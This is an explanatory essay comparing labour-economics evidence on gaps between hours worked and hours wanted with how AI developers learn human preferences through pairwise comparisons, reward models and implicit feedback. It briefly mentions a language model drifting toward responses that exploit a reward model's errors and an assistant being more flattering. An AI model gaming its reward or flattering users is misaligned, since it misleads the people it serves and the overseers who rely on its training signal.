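# What the gap between hours worked and hours wanted teaches about learning human preferences for AI

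## Hours of work, human feedback and the problem they share

Labour economists have long compared the hours people work with the hours they say they want to work. The two often differ, and the difference is hard to interpret. AI developers face a similar difficulty when they train a model on human feedback, because they too must infer what people value from what they do and say.

Take an invented worker. She works 40 hours a week at €20 an hour. She tells a survey interviewer that she would rather work 33, with her pay falling in proportion, and she has never asked her employer for a change. An observer who wants to know which hours suit her could conclude any of these things:

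- She prefers 40. Nobody forces her to keep the job, and the 33 is just talk.
- She prefers 33, but her employer offers 40 or nothing, so asking would be pointless.
- She prefers 33 and could have it, but then a colleague who stays at 40 would get the promotion.
- She prefers 33 by so little that the awkwardness of asking outweighs the gain.
- She misunderstood the question and was thinking of 33 hours at her present pay.
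- She would be happiest at 25, but after years of full-time work 33 is the lowest figure she takes seriously.

The facts given fit all six readings. Someone who planned her week from her behaviour alone would schedule 40 hours of work, and someone who went by her answer would schedule 33. If the last reading is right, both would be wrong.

### The textbook model of hours

*Work Hours Mismatch* (Lachowska, Mas and colleagues, 2024) traces the standard model of labour supply to Lionel Robbins in 1930 and John Hicks in 1946. A worker in this model has a utility function u(e, h), which rises with her earnings e and falls with her hours h. Her earnings are her wage w times her hours, e = wh, so the wage is the price of an hour off.

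She weighs that price against her marginal rate of substitution (MRS), the extra pay that would just make up for one more hour of work. In symbols,

MRS = −(∂u/∂h) / (∂u/∂e).

A worker who can choose her hours freely stops where MRS = w. If her MRS is below the wage, another hour pays more than the least she would accept for it, so she works it. If her MRS is above the wage, she does better to drop an hour.

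One utility function that Lachowska and colleagues use is u = wh − φh^μ. Here φ measures how much a person dislikes work, and μ, which is greater than 1, makes each hour harder than the one before. If μ = 2 and φ is chosen so that the invented worker is content at 33 hours, her MRS is €20 at 33 hours and about €24 at 40. Dividing her MRS at 40 hours by her €20 wage gives an MRS-to-wage ratio of 1.21. A worker wants fewer hours when this ratio is above 1 and more when it is below 1.

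By the same function, going down to 33 hours would cost her €140 a week in pay and relieve her of work she counts as a burden of about €155, a net gain of only €15. (With μ = 3, the gain is about €32.) Closing a seven-hour gap may therefore be worth rather little to the person who has it, and her failure to ask for a change is weak evidence that she wants none.

All this assumes that the worker can choose her hours. The economist H. Gregg Lewis complained in the 1960s that the theory had no place for employers, who care how long their staff work. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) likewise starts from the observation that few workers set their own hours. An hours constraint is a limit, usually set by the employer or the law, on the hours a worker can get.

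### Measuring what workers do and what they want

Actual hours are the hours a person usually works per week. Desired hours are the hours she says she would work if she could choose, with pay changing in proportion. The German Socio-Economic Panel, an annual household survey, has included a question of this kind since 1985. It asks how many hours people would want to work if they could choose, given that their income "would change according to the number of hours". Jarosch and colleagues read the answer as the respondent's solution to the textbook problem, the hours at which her MRS equals her current wage. As they point out, she doesn't need to know her hourly pay to answer, only that her pay would rise or fall in proportion to her hours.

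The hours gap is desired hours minus actual hours, so the invented worker has a gap of −7. She is overemployed, meaning that she works more than she wants to at her current wage. A worker who wants more hours is underemployed. Her position is common, at least in Germany, where more than two-thirds of the full-time workers in the 2019 sample of Jarosch and colleagues reported wanting fewer hours.

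Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The 40 hours the worker works look like a revealed preference, and the 33 she says she wants are a stated one. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) gives the usual reasons for distrusting both kinds: stated preferences tend to reflect ideals and socially desirable answers, while revealed preferences are inferred from behaviour that context and trade-offs constrain.

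The formal theory of revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) notes that the theory assumes one person choosing from explicit budget sets. The analyst therefore knows the choice set, meaning the options the person could have chosen. That assumption is reasonable for a shopper facing posted prices, but much less so for a worker whose employer may never have offered 33 hours. Analysts can still use revealed preference without assuming that someone who works 40 hours wants to work 40 hours. Lachowska and colleagues infer how workers in Washington State value longer or shorter hours from which employers they voluntarily move to.

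### How developers train an AI on human feedback

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, begins as a predictor of text. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing to predict the next word or part of a word, and then on examples of good answers. The stage that matters here comes afterwards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure:

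1. The model produces two or more responses to the same prompt.
2. A person compares them and marks the better one. This is a pairwise comparison.
3. Developers fit a reward model to many such judgments. Often they take a pretrained language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number, then adjust it until the responses people preferred get the higher scores.
4. They train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with.

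Liu and colleagues illustrate the second step with a case from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgments of AI responses. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that such facts change and are worth checking. The participant preferred the second answer, but that single bit of information doesn't show whether they liked the correct name, the reminder or the greater length.

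The fourth step includes a penalty because the reward model is only an estimate. Without the penalty, the language model can drift towards responses that score well only because of the estimate's errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons, whose raw score should not be read as an absolute measure of value. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but the best known, direct preference optimisation, keeps the same statistical model of how people choose.

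Developers now use AI raters and automatic checks, such as whether an answer to a mathematical problem is right, as well as people to label data. Rawat remarks that when an AI does the labelling, the preferences in the data no longer come from a sample of people. The comparison with working hours concerns the feedback people still give.

### From choices to values

Raters disagree with one another and with themselves, so the third step needs a rule that links values to probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula. Write V(a) for the value of response a. Then

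P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(a) − V(b)))).

Suppose V(a) = 2 and V(b) = 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, that a rater prefers a. With equal values the probability is one half, and with a difference of 3 it is 0.95. Developers run the calculation backwards, inferring that V(a) exceeds V(b) by about 1 if 73 raters in 100 prefer a.

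Values of 102 and 101 would have given the same 0.73. Comparisons therefore determine only the differences between values, as Liu and colleagues stress, and a response can win every comparison it enters and still be poor. A single V also represents all the raters together, whereas the hours gap at least describes one person. Rawat points out that when raters differ, pooling their judgments does not recover a neutral "human preference", since the score depends on who did the rating and how the fitting procedure weights their judgments.

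*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the Bradley-Terry formula from a model of choice. Each option has a value V plus a random term that the analyst cannot see, and the person takes whichever option has the higher total. If the random terms are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. The random term might stand for mood, inattention or a reason that nobody recorded.

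With more than two options, the same assumptions give the logit formula:

P(a) = exp(V(a)) / Σ exp(V(b)),

where the sum runs over every option in the choice set, a included. Two options bring back Bradley-Terry. To see it at work on hours, let the invented worker choose among jobs of 20, 33 and 40 hours. Value each job by the utility function above, with μ = 2, and divide by 15 to set the size of the random term. She takes the 33-hour job with probability 0.71, the 40-hour job with probability 0.26 and the 20-hour job with probability 0.02.

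Economists know this formula from Daniel McFadden's work of the 1970s, and labour economists fit it to choices among jobs and among levels of hours. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) applies it to language models, for raters who pick or rank several responses at once. Anyone who uses the formula has to know which options its sum includes. Zeng and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation of learning from observed choices, and with hours it becomes a problem as soon as an employer has removed some of the options.

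### What researchers have already connected

Much of the work needed to connect the two fields has already been done. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) treat inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring rewards from behaviour, as a form of preference elicitation. Their experiments showed that an algorithm could recover preferences from someone who pursued them imperfectly, then find a course of action that served those preferences better than the person's own. We would want roughly the same for the worker with the 40-hour week.

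Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists independently arrived at nearly the same mathematics. Economists attribute the randomness in behaviour to things the person knows and the analyst does not, whereas computer scientists build a taste for varied action into their models. Both have the problem that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well. The analyst cannot choose among them by collecting more data of the same kind, and so has to add assumptions.

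The closest link to labour economics is a simulation by Rawat, in which an artificial worker searches for a job and cares about the wage and about amenities such as flexibility and a short commute. The analyst never sees her utility function, only which of two career paths she prefers, "exactly as in stated-preference surveys in labor economics". A model with the right form of utility reached 99.9 per cent of the best attainable result after 25 comparisons. A flexible neural network needed 5,000 to do as well. A model that treated all jobs as having the same amenities stayed at 91 per cent however many comparisons it got. Rawat specified the worker's tastes in advance, so these results cannot show how real people answer, but they do show that more feedback cannot always make up for a variable missing from the model.

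Researchers have already drawn the parallel between economic choice models and AI training, and the distinction between stated and revealed preference. Extending the parallel to the hours gap, which involves employers, rival colleagues and changing wants, is an inference from their work. It is marked as an inference where later passages rely on it.

### Which AI signals are behaviour and which are reports

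*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models very different kinds of feedback in the same way, as choices from a set of options where better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. The set may be explicit, as when a person chooses between two responses, or implicit, in which case the analyst has to guess it and may guess wrong. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model for demonstrations, comparisons and a person's decision to switch a robot off.

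The scheme leaves out whether the person has to live with what she picks, and this matters for hours. The table sorts the main signals by this distinction. The entries in the last column are inferences.

| Signal | What the person does | Does she live with the result? | Nearest counterpart in data on hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit feedback | Clicks, copies an answer, comes back the next day | Yes | Staying in a job or leaving it |
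| Written instruction or survey answer | Says what she wants | Only if someone acts on it | Desired hours |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks the better of two responses | Usually not | Picking one of two job offers described in a survey |

Implicit feedback is behaviour. In the largest published example of learning from behaviour that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers at Google Maps inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Those travellers had to sit in the traffic on the routes they chose. Written instructions and surveys are reports, which have the usual weakness that people can express a wish without giving anything up for it.

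Pairwise comparisons are harder to classify as stated or revealed preference, and researchers disagree about them. Rawat likens them to stated-preference surveys. Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, count people's ratings of AI responses as revealed preference and their survey answers about what matters to them as stated. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, similarly treat written prompts as stated preference and choices as revealed.

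Both classifications are partly right. A rater's comparison is like behaviour because she chooses between concrete responses instead of describing her tastes in the abstract. But she is usually judging answers to a stranger's question, and if the medical advice she preferred is wrong, she will not be the one who follows it. A comparison is best treated as a mixture of behaviour and report, in proportions that vary. A user who compares two drafts of her own letter and sends the one she picked, for example, is close to making a real choice.

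Someone who works 40 hours a week feels the consequences herself, but an observer cannot tell what else she could have chosen. When a rater compares AI responses, the observer can see all the options on the screen, but the consequences of the choice fall on someone else.

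## How far hours worked differ from hours wanted

The average German full-time worker wants to work about five hours a week less than they do, compared with seven for the invented worker. Jarosch and colleagues studied 8,388 full-time employees aged 18 to 65 from the 2019 wave of the Socio-Economic Panel. On average, they usually worked 42.74 hours a week and wanted to work 37.48. More than two-thirds wanted fewer hours, nearly a quarter wanted exactly the hours they had, and fewer than one in ten wanted more.

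### What workers report

The gap grows with the hours people work, and those who work 50 hours or more want to work over ten fewer. Part of this increase comes from misreporting, because people who overstate their actual hours also overstate their gap. The hourly wage makes little difference, and people with and without children at home report similar gaps.

The average gap has stayed at four to five hours since 1985, though the share of full-timers who want fewer hours rose from about 60 per cent to about 75 per cent in 2021. A gap this stable is unlikely to reflect passing moods, but the answers may still be inaccurate, because a quirk in the question could produce an equally stable gap. Another large German survey, which words the question differently, finds that only about one worker in ten wants any change.

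People who work fewer hours answer differently. Wanger and Weber (2023), in *Arbeitszeit*, use the same panel but include part-timers. In 2021, men in part-time jobs wanted to work a little over an hour more a week than they did, and women wanted to work 0.8 hours less. People in "mini-jobs", which average about 11 to 14 hours a week, wanted about four hours more. So while Germans with long weeks want to work less, many with very short weeks want to work more.

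For Britain, Jarosch and colleagues use a household panel survey that ran from 1991 to 2008. Respondents chose between working fewer hours, more hours or the same number, assuming the same hourly pay. Between 35 and 40 per cent of full-time workers chose fewer hours, and only a small share chose more.

In US surveys, by contrast, more full-time workers want longer hours than shorter ones. In April 2024 the same authors put their own question to a national sample and used 1,434 answers from full-time workers. The question specified that pay would change by the same percentage as hours. Respondents worked 41.74 hours on average and wanted 44.58. Over 40 per cent wanted more hours, and only slightly more than 20 per cent wanted fewer. US government surveys from 1985 and 2001 also found that many more full-timers wanted longer hours than wanted shorter ones.

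### What a shorter week would be worth

To put a value on the German gaps, Jarosch and colleagues give each worker the utility function

u = log c − βh³/3,

where c is her consumption, h her hours and β her distaste for work. They choose β so that the hours she says she wants are the best for her at her current wage. Her MRS-to-wage ratio is then her actual hours divided by her desired hours, cubed. For the invented worker that makes (40/33)³, or 1.78. The average in the German sample is 1.55.

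The simpler function used earlier put the invented worker's ratio at 1.21, from the same two numbers. The two functions differ in the elasticity of her hours, the percentage by which she would lengthen her week if an hour paid 1 per cent more and she were no richer overall. The simpler function sets it at 1 and this one at a third. A low elasticity means that she wants close to 33 hours whatever the wage, so being seven hours off is worse for her.

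Bergstrom, Dodds and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Welfare Cost of Labor Supply Frictions*, use just this elasticity and the percentage gap to estimate what people would pay to be free of whatever keeps them from their ideal hours. For modest gaps, a textbook approximation shows how the two combine:

gain ≈ ½ × earnings at desired hours × (proportional gap)² / elasticity.

The invented worker would earn €660 a week at her desired hours, and her gap is 21 per cent of those hours. The gain from closing the gap is about €15 a week, as before, if her elasticity is 1, and about €45 if it is a third. Her survey answer is the same in both cases, so anyone who converts reported gaps into money has to get the elasticity from another source.

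Jarosch and colleagues then simulate a legal limit on the working week, starting from Germany's present 48 hours and lowering it an hour at a time. People already below the new limit keep their hours, and people between the new limit and 48 hours come down to it. For people who work more than 48 hours, the researchers try three assumptions, ranging from full compliance to no effect. The best limit is about 37 hours under all three. In the current version of the paper, a 37-hour limit raises welfare by 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP, down from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent in the March 2025 version.

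That gain counts only the benefit to workers. Shorter hours also leave machines and offices idle and reduce tax revenue, which people have no reason to consider when answering a survey about their own hours. In the March 2025 version, Jarosch and colleagues subtract these losses. If people produce no more per hour in a shorter week, any cap below 43 hours leaves the country as a whole worse off. If output per hour rises as much as a comparison of German workers with different hours suggests, the best cap is 36 hours and the net gain is 3.88 per cent of GDP.

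Whether limiting hours raises welfare therefore depends on productivity, and the evidence for the optimistic case is not strong. In the German data, hourly pay peaks at around 35 hours, and someone who works 36 hours earns roughly 15 per cent more per hour than a comparable person who works 46. Jarosch and colleagues think this understates the benefit of shorter hours, because in American data more productive people tend to work longer. But they calculate hourly pay by dividing monthly pay by reported hours, so a salaried worker who exaggerates her hours or works unpaid overtime looks less productive. This may explain some of the 15 per cent difference. For the United States, Jarosch and colleagues think it unlikely that any tighter limit would raise welfare.

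### Splitting hours between workers and employers

Lachowska and colleagues (*Econometrica*, 2026) use pay records from Washington State to estimate what workers want without asking them. Washington is the only US state that uses hours of work to decide who qualifies for unemployment insurance, so employers there must report each worker's paid hours every quarter. The main sample covers 3.7 million workers and 168,000 employers through 2014.

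The first step splits each person's hours, in logarithms, into parts:

log hours = worker effect + employer effect + year effect + remainder.

The worker effect is whatever a person takes with her from job to job, and the employer effect is whatever people who work at the same place have in common. Researchers can separate the two only by using data on people who change jobs. If someone works 40 hours at a firm where everybody works 40, researchers cannot tell from her records at that firm alone whether her hours are due to her or the firm.

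Lachowska and colleagues sort employers into quarters by how many hours a job mover's co-workers work. People who moved from the bottom quarter to the top worked about 31 per cent more hours, after adjusting for the change among people who moved within the bottom quarter. People who moved from the top to the bottom worked about 24 per cent fewer, which is a change of nearly the same size in logarithms. The pattern is almost the same for moves between employers with similar pay, so higher wages do not explain the extra hours.

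Across the whole sample, employer effects account for about 27 per cent of the variation in hours, and worker effects for only 7 per cent. For hourly wages, the shares are 11 per cent for employers and 54 per cent for workers. People who change jobs largely keep their pay level but take on the hours of the new employer. The correlation between worker and employer effects on hours is only 0.05, so people inclined to long hours are hardly more likely than others to work where hours are long. Workers with less education are especially likely to be inclined to long hours but work for an employer with short hours.

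These percentages leave about two-thirds of the variation unexplained, and much of that is change over time within a single job. Applying the same split to how much hours fluctuate within jobs shows that employers again matter more than workers, which suggests that these changes are not mainly workers adjusting their hours to suit themselves.

They take the worker effect as a measure of taste, which is questionable because a sick parent or a long commute would also affect a person's hours from job to job. They support this reading by noting that worker effects account for about 65 per cent of the difference in hours between men and women, and that earlier surveys found women more content with their shorter hours. This evidence is suggestive at best, but the estimates of what people want come from the next step, which uses the employer effects.

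### Ranking employers by who moves where

PageRank is the method that Google's founders devised to rank web pages. A page ranks high if other high-ranking pages link to it. The economist Isaac Sorkin adapted it to employers in 2018, with job moves in place of links. An employer ranks high if it attracts people from other high-ranking employers and loses few of its own. Writing v for an employer's value to workers,

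exp(v of j) = Σ (moves from k to j / all moves out of j) × exp(v of k),

where the sum runs over every employer k that loses workers to j.

Suppose there are just two employers, and 60 people move from A to B while 30 move from B to A. Then exp(v) is twice as large for B as for A (60/30), so B's value exceeds A's by log 2, about 0.69. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the same difference if raters prefer response B to response A in 60 comparisons out of 90. The results match because Sorkin also adds a random Gumbel term to each worker's view of each employer. With thousands of employers, a computer solves all the equations together, and a correction adjusts for some employers being bigger or making more offers than others.

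The third step asks what high-ranking employers have in common. Lachowska and colleagues fit a regression that predicts v from the employer's effect on hourly wages and its effect on hours, comparing employers in the same sector. Call the two coefficients θw and θh. Then

MRS-to-wage ratio = 1 − θh/θw.

Suppose an employer offers longer hours at the same hourly wage. If its workers already have the hours they want, the extra pay from a slightly longer week is worth only as much to them as the time they give up. They are indifferent to the change, so θh is zero and the ratio is 1. If they did not mind working at all, they would care only about their total earnings, and 10 per cent more hours would be as good as 10 per cent more pay per hour. θh would then equal θw, and the ratio would be 0.

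In the October 2024 working paper, θh is 5.54 and θw is 7.00, which gives a ratio of 0.21. Jobs with long hours also tend to come with better health and pension contributions, and allowing for these raises the ratio to 0.31. Young people lower this average because they make a disproportionate share of job moves and often haven't yet reached a decent job. The published article by Lachowska and colleagues puts the ratio at 0.5 to 0.6 for prime-age (mid-career) workers, who would work an extra hour for little more than half their usual pay. In the working paper, the ratio comes close to 1 only at ages 56 to 60. One of its appendices gives 0.36 for everyone between 30 and 50, so the precise figure deserves little weight, but it stays well below 1 in every variation the authors try for that age group.

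To estimate how many more hours people want, which can't be measured from a ratio at current hours, Lachowska and colleagues sort employers into ten groups by wage and ten by hours. At each wage level, they find the hours group with the highest PageRank value and treat its hours as optimal. Actual hours differ from this optimum by about 15 per cent on average, counting deviations in both directions, and most fall short of it. The average worker would need a 12 per cent higher wage at her present employer to be as well off as with ideal hours elsewhere. Gaps are largest at low-wage employers. People in finance and in transport and warehousing work slightly more than the optimum on average.

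The paper checks the 12 per cent with a simple calculation. A worker earns $20 an hour and wants 40 hours but gets 34. If she values the leisure she would give up at only $6 an hour, the missing six hours are worth 6 × $14 = $84 a week, or about 12 per cent of her $680 pay. This estimate is on the high side because it values each hour of leisure at $6 up to the fortieth hour of work. In the textbook model that value would rise to $20, and if it rose steadily the loss would be half as large. But fitting a smooth curve to the ranking instead of using ten groups gives 32 per cent, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

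### Why people change jobs

All of this depends on the model's assumption about why people change jobs. In the model, a worker occasionally gets an offer from another employer and takes the better of the two jobs. Any direct move between employers counts as voluntary. But someone who expects redundancies and takes the first job she can find also moves directly, and in the ranking her new employer still counts as the one she prefers.

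The model also assumes that everyone ranks employers alike, apart from the random term. Separate rankings for men and women are very similar, with a correlation of about 0.95, and so are the resulting estimates of the wage increase people would need. This suggests that the two groups have similar preferences on average, but individuals may still differ widely. The "optimal" hours are those of the most attractive employers at a given wage, so they are the same for a parent who would love 25 hours and a neighbour who would happily work 50. The 15 per cent measures the distance from these popular hours, and anyone with unusual tastes may be much further from her own ideal, or much closer to it.

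The most serious worry is that employers with long hours are attractive for some other reason. If the measured ratio is 0.55 but the true one is 1, a job with 10 per cent longer hours would need unrecorded advantages worth about 4.5 per cent of the wage, which is conceivable. Lachowska and colleagues look for such advantages. Adding job security to the regression hardly changes the result. They also check 97 other job features in a national survey, from noise to prospects of promotion, and find no clear relation to hours for 81 of them. The rest are mixed, since people with long hours more often get to apply their own ideas but also report more stress and more bullying. A hidden advantage large enough to overturn the finding therefore seems unlikely, though the survey has at most about 1,400 usable answers to each question, and it covers workers across the country rather than the ranked employers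 in particular.

Another limitation is that the records contain paid hours, which can differ from hours worked. When an employer does not track a salaried worker's time, the state instructs it to report 40 hours a week, so a lawyer who works 55 hours may be recorded as working 40. Removing the jobs that are probably salaried doesn't change the main conclusions, but it also removes many of the people most likely to be overemployed.

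### Reports in Germany, job moves in the United States

The two main results come from different countries and different methods. German workers' survey answers imply an MRS-to-wage ratio of 1.55, which suggests they want more free time, while American job moves imply a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6, which suggests workers want more money. This difference alone doesn't show that people say they want one thing and act as though they want another. The American survey makes it possible to change only the country, by comparing it with the German survey, or only the method, by comparing it with the American job moves.

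| Study | Country | Evidence | Workers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarosch and colleagues | Germany, 2019 | Survey answers | Full-time | Over two-thirds want fewer hours, under a tenth want more |
| Jarosch and colleagues | Britain, 1991–2008 | Survey answers | Full-time | 35 to 40 per cent want fewer hours, few want more |
| Jarosch and colleagues | United States, 2024 | Survey answers | Full-time | Just over 20 per cent want fewer hours, over 40 per cent want more |
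| Lachowska and colleagues | Washington State, up to 2014 | Job moves | Full-time and part-time | Ratio of 0.5 to 0.6 at prime age, so most want more hours |

Germans and Americans give opposite answers to similar survey questions, but American answers are consistent with American job moves. Other American surveys agree. Lachowska and colleagues cite an experiment by Arindrajit Dube, Suresh Naidu and Adam Reich in which Walmart employees judged hypothetical job offers and valued extra weekly hours above every other feature. The contrast is therefore mainly between countries, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that people's actions contradict what they say they want.

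The American survey and the evidence from job moves agree on the direction of the gap but not on its size. The cubed formula gives a ratio of about 0.82 for the American survey averages and about 1.48 for the German ones, while job moves imply a ratio well below 0.82. The pay records include part-timers, who have more reason to want extra hours, and they span the recession after 2008, when employers' influence on hours grew. The evidence doesn't settle whether these differences account for the discrepancy or the surveys understate how much people want longer hours.

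None of these studies ranks German employers by job moves, either. If one did and found a ratio below 1, there would be a real conflict between what Germans say and what they do. The missing comparison is part of a wider gap in the evidence. *Shorter hours wanted?*, a review of 173 studies by Antal (2024), found that research on working-time mismatches mostly uses surveys from a small group of rich countries.

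Why should the two countries differ at all? Jarosch and colleagues leave the question open. The model used by Lachowska and colleagues at least shows how employers could push hours in either direction. Suppose that a worker's revenue grows with her hours raised to a power α, and that the employer keeps a share p of it as profit. Where the employer sets no hard ceiling, worker and employer settle on hours at which

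MRS-to-wage ratio = α / (1 − p).

If people tire, so that α is 0.7, and the employer keeps 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.78. The last hour brings in less than it costs in wages, so the employer gives the worker fewer hours than she wants. If each employee comes with a large fixed cost, such as training or a daily handover, α can exceed 1, and employers want longer weeks than workers do. A large profit share has the same effect, because it holds wages down. Neither study provides evidence on whether German and American employers differ in these ways.

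Albinowski and Franaszek (2024), in *Minimum Hours Constraints*, use earnings data from 19 European countries to estimate how strongly firms resist part-time work, given the kind of people they employ. They find that firms in the same sector differ substantially. Someone who wants to work 25 hours a week may be able to do so at one company but not at a competitor.

### Movers and stayers

If workers could choose their hours freely, they would not need to change jobs to change their hours. Joseph Altonji and Christina Paxson tested this in the 1980s and found, as Lachowska and colleagues report, that hours change much more for people who move to a new job than for people who stay. This may be because people move when their wants change, so that their new hours reflect those wants rather than the new employer. The Washington records give some reason to doubt this explanation, because movers'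 hours show no large shift in the years before they leave, and whether their hours rise or fall afterwards depends on how long people at the new workplace work. But the records would not show a sudden change in wants at the time of the move, as Lachowska and colleagues concede.

Claudio Labanca and Dario Pozzoli approached the question from inside the firm, in a 2022 study that Lachowska and colleagues also describe. Using Danish records that link workers to their employers, they measured how much hours vary among the people in each firm. Little variation suggests that the firm imposes one schedule on everybody. When tax rates changed, and with them the reward for an extra hour, workers in such firms adjusted their hours less than workers in firms with more varied hours. An economist who took the small response at face value would conclude that these people hardly care what an hour pays.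 A simpler explanation is that they had no way to respond. (Firms with uniform hours may also attract people with uniform tastes, but that alone would not stop them all from reacting to a tax change.)

We can therefore learn most about what people want from their behaviour when they had a real choice, and for hours of work that is usually the choice between employers. A worker who spends ten years at 40 hours a week in the same job may have made only one decision, which was to accept the post. If she changes employers, we know at least that she had two options and chose one. The research that Wanger and Weber review suggests that changing jobs also makes a mismatch in hours more likely to end, though many people who had wanted more hours end up with more than they wanted.

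Even workers who change employers are choosing between whole jobs, which combine hours with pay. In the Washington data, high-wage workers tend to join employers with long hours although they have no particular preference for long hours, probably because those employers pay well. If we saw one such worker change jobs, we might easily conclude that she wanted longer hours. Lachowska and colleagues can separate hours from pay only because they observe very many moves between employers that combine the two differently.

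The same reasoning should apply to implicit feedback on AI systems, although this is an inference that these studies do not test. An employee who uses the only assistant her company has licensed is like the worker who stays at 40 hours, and her daily use is poor evidence that she likes it. If she drops one assistant for another that was equally available, that is better evidence of what she prefers. But the new one may be cheaper, faster and more flattering, and her switch alone cannot show which of these she wanted.

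## How the question changes the answer

In 2015, 18.0 million German employees wanted to work fewer hours, according to the Socio-Economic Panel. The microcensus, an official survey of about 690,000 people a year in which only about one worker in ten wants any change, puts the number at 1.0 million. Among respondents who wanted a change, nearly three-quarters in the microcensus wanted more hours, whereas over three-quarters in the panel wanted fewer. Both questionnaires remind respondents that pay would change with hours, so the conflict does not arise because one of them left pay out.

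### Explanations that fall short

Rengers, Bringmann and Holst (2017) examined the possible causes one by one in *Arbeitszeiten und Arbeitszeitwünsche*. They work for the statistical office and the research institute that run the two surveys, so they had access to the details of both.

The published microcensus figure covers everyone in work aged 15 to 74, including the self-employed, while the panel figure covers employees aged 18 to 64. Rengers and colleagues recounted both for ages 20 to 64 and treated apprentices, second jobs and parental leave the same way in each survey. The microcensus figure became 0.9 million, or 2.6 per cent of workers, and the panel figure became 18.7 million, or 56.7 per cent, so the gap grew slightly.

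The choice of baseline may also explain some of the difference. Panel respondents give their desired hours first, then their contractual hours, then their actual hours, and the question doesn't specify which baseline to use. If the researchers subtract contractual instead of actual hours, the share of employees who want fewer hours drops from 56.5 to 28.6 per cent, and the share who want more rises from 15.0 to 23.8 per cent. But 28.6 per cent is still eleven times the microcensus figure. Using contractual hours also isn't obviously more accurate, since someone who wants to stop doing unpaid overtime does want to work less.

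Until the end of 2016, the law obliged microcensus respondents to say whether they wanted more hours but let them skip the question about fewer. About 13 per cent skipped it in 2015. Rengers and colleagues calculate that if the question had been compulsory and every extra answer had been a yes, the share wanting fewer hours would have reached 12.6 per cent. When the question became compulsory in January 2017, refusals fell to about 2 per cent, but the share of workers wanting fewer hours rose only from 2.9 per cent in the previous quarter to 3.2 per cent.

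The microcensus also lets one adult answer for the rest of the household, which happened for about a fifth of workers. Relatives seem to overlook some dissatisfaction. They reported a wish for fewer hours in 1.9 per cent of cases, against 3.0 per cent for people who answered for themselves. But 3.0 per cent is still far from the panel's figure. Rounding answers to whole hours makes almost no difference.

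The wording about pay may matter more. In 2008 the statisticians added "with correspondingly higher earnings" to the microcensus question about longer hours, which had not mentioned money before, and the number of people who wanted more hours rose from 3.2 to 5.3 million. Among men in full-time work it almost quadrupled. An earlier analysis that Rengers and colleagues cite attributes about 1.6 million of these people to the new phrase, assuming that full-timers' wishes would not otherwise have changed. The question about shorter hours has always included "with correspondingly lower earnings", so nobody can measure how many people that phrase puts off.

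The panel question includes only the condition that earnings would change in line with hours, so respondents have to work out for themselves that fewer hours mean less money. Holst and Bringmann (2017), in *Arbeitszeitwünsche von Beschäftigten*, warn that some may not. The invented worker discussed earlier may have made this mistake and meant 33 hours at her present pay. If the mistake is common, the panel overstates how many people are overemployed, by an unknown amount.

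### Dropping the filter question

The remaining difference is the order of the questions. A microcensus interviewer first asks whether the person would like to work more and, if not, whether they would like to work less. Only people who want a change are then asked for a number of hours. These sorting questions are called filter questions. The panel has none and asks everyone for a number.

*Mehr oder weniger arbeiten?* (Tobsch, Matiaske and colleagues, 2018) uses a natural experiment on this point. The Families in Germany study covered more than 4,500 households, chosen because they had low incomes, a single parent, several children or a very young child. From 2010 to 2013 its questionnaire included a filter question on whether respondents would rather reduce, increase or keep their hours. In 2014 the panel took over these families and gave them its standard question, which has no filter.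 The first half of the question, about choosing one's own hours with pay changing to match, was the same in both versions. The panel's main sample never had the filter, so it serves as a control group.

| Employees who want | Families 2013, filter | Families 2014, no filter | Main sample 2013, no filter | Main sample 2014, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hours | 16.3% | 53.2% | 61.4% | 57.0% |
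| No change | 69.1% | 26.0% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| More hours | 14.6% | 20.7% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

The share of the family sample wanting fewer hours had stayed between 14 and 16 per cent for four years. After the filter was removed, that share more than tripled, while the share in the main sample fell by four percentage points. The average hours gap in the family sample, counting people who wanted no change as zero, went from −0.3 to −2.4 hours. An economist who used the 2013 answers would have concluded that these parents worked about as many hours as they wanted, on average.

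The filter removed a larger share of the small wishes than of the large ones. In 2013, 17 per cent of the main sample wanted to cut between five and eight hours, against 4 per cent of the filtered families. For cuts of 12 hours or more, the figures were 11 and 6 per cent. So roughly half of the wishes for the biggest cuts passed the filter, but only about a quarter of the middling ones and almost none below three hours. People whose wishes passed wanted to cut 11 to 12 hours on average, compared with about 8 without a filter. The invented worker, with her gap of seven hours, would probably have said "keep".

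This is roughly what one would expect if people mention a change only when enough is at stake. By the approximation given earlier, the benefit of closing a gap grows with its square, so a gap of 14 hours matters four times as much as a gap of seven. (The comparison is between two different groups of people, but once both had the same question in 2014 their answers were much alike.)

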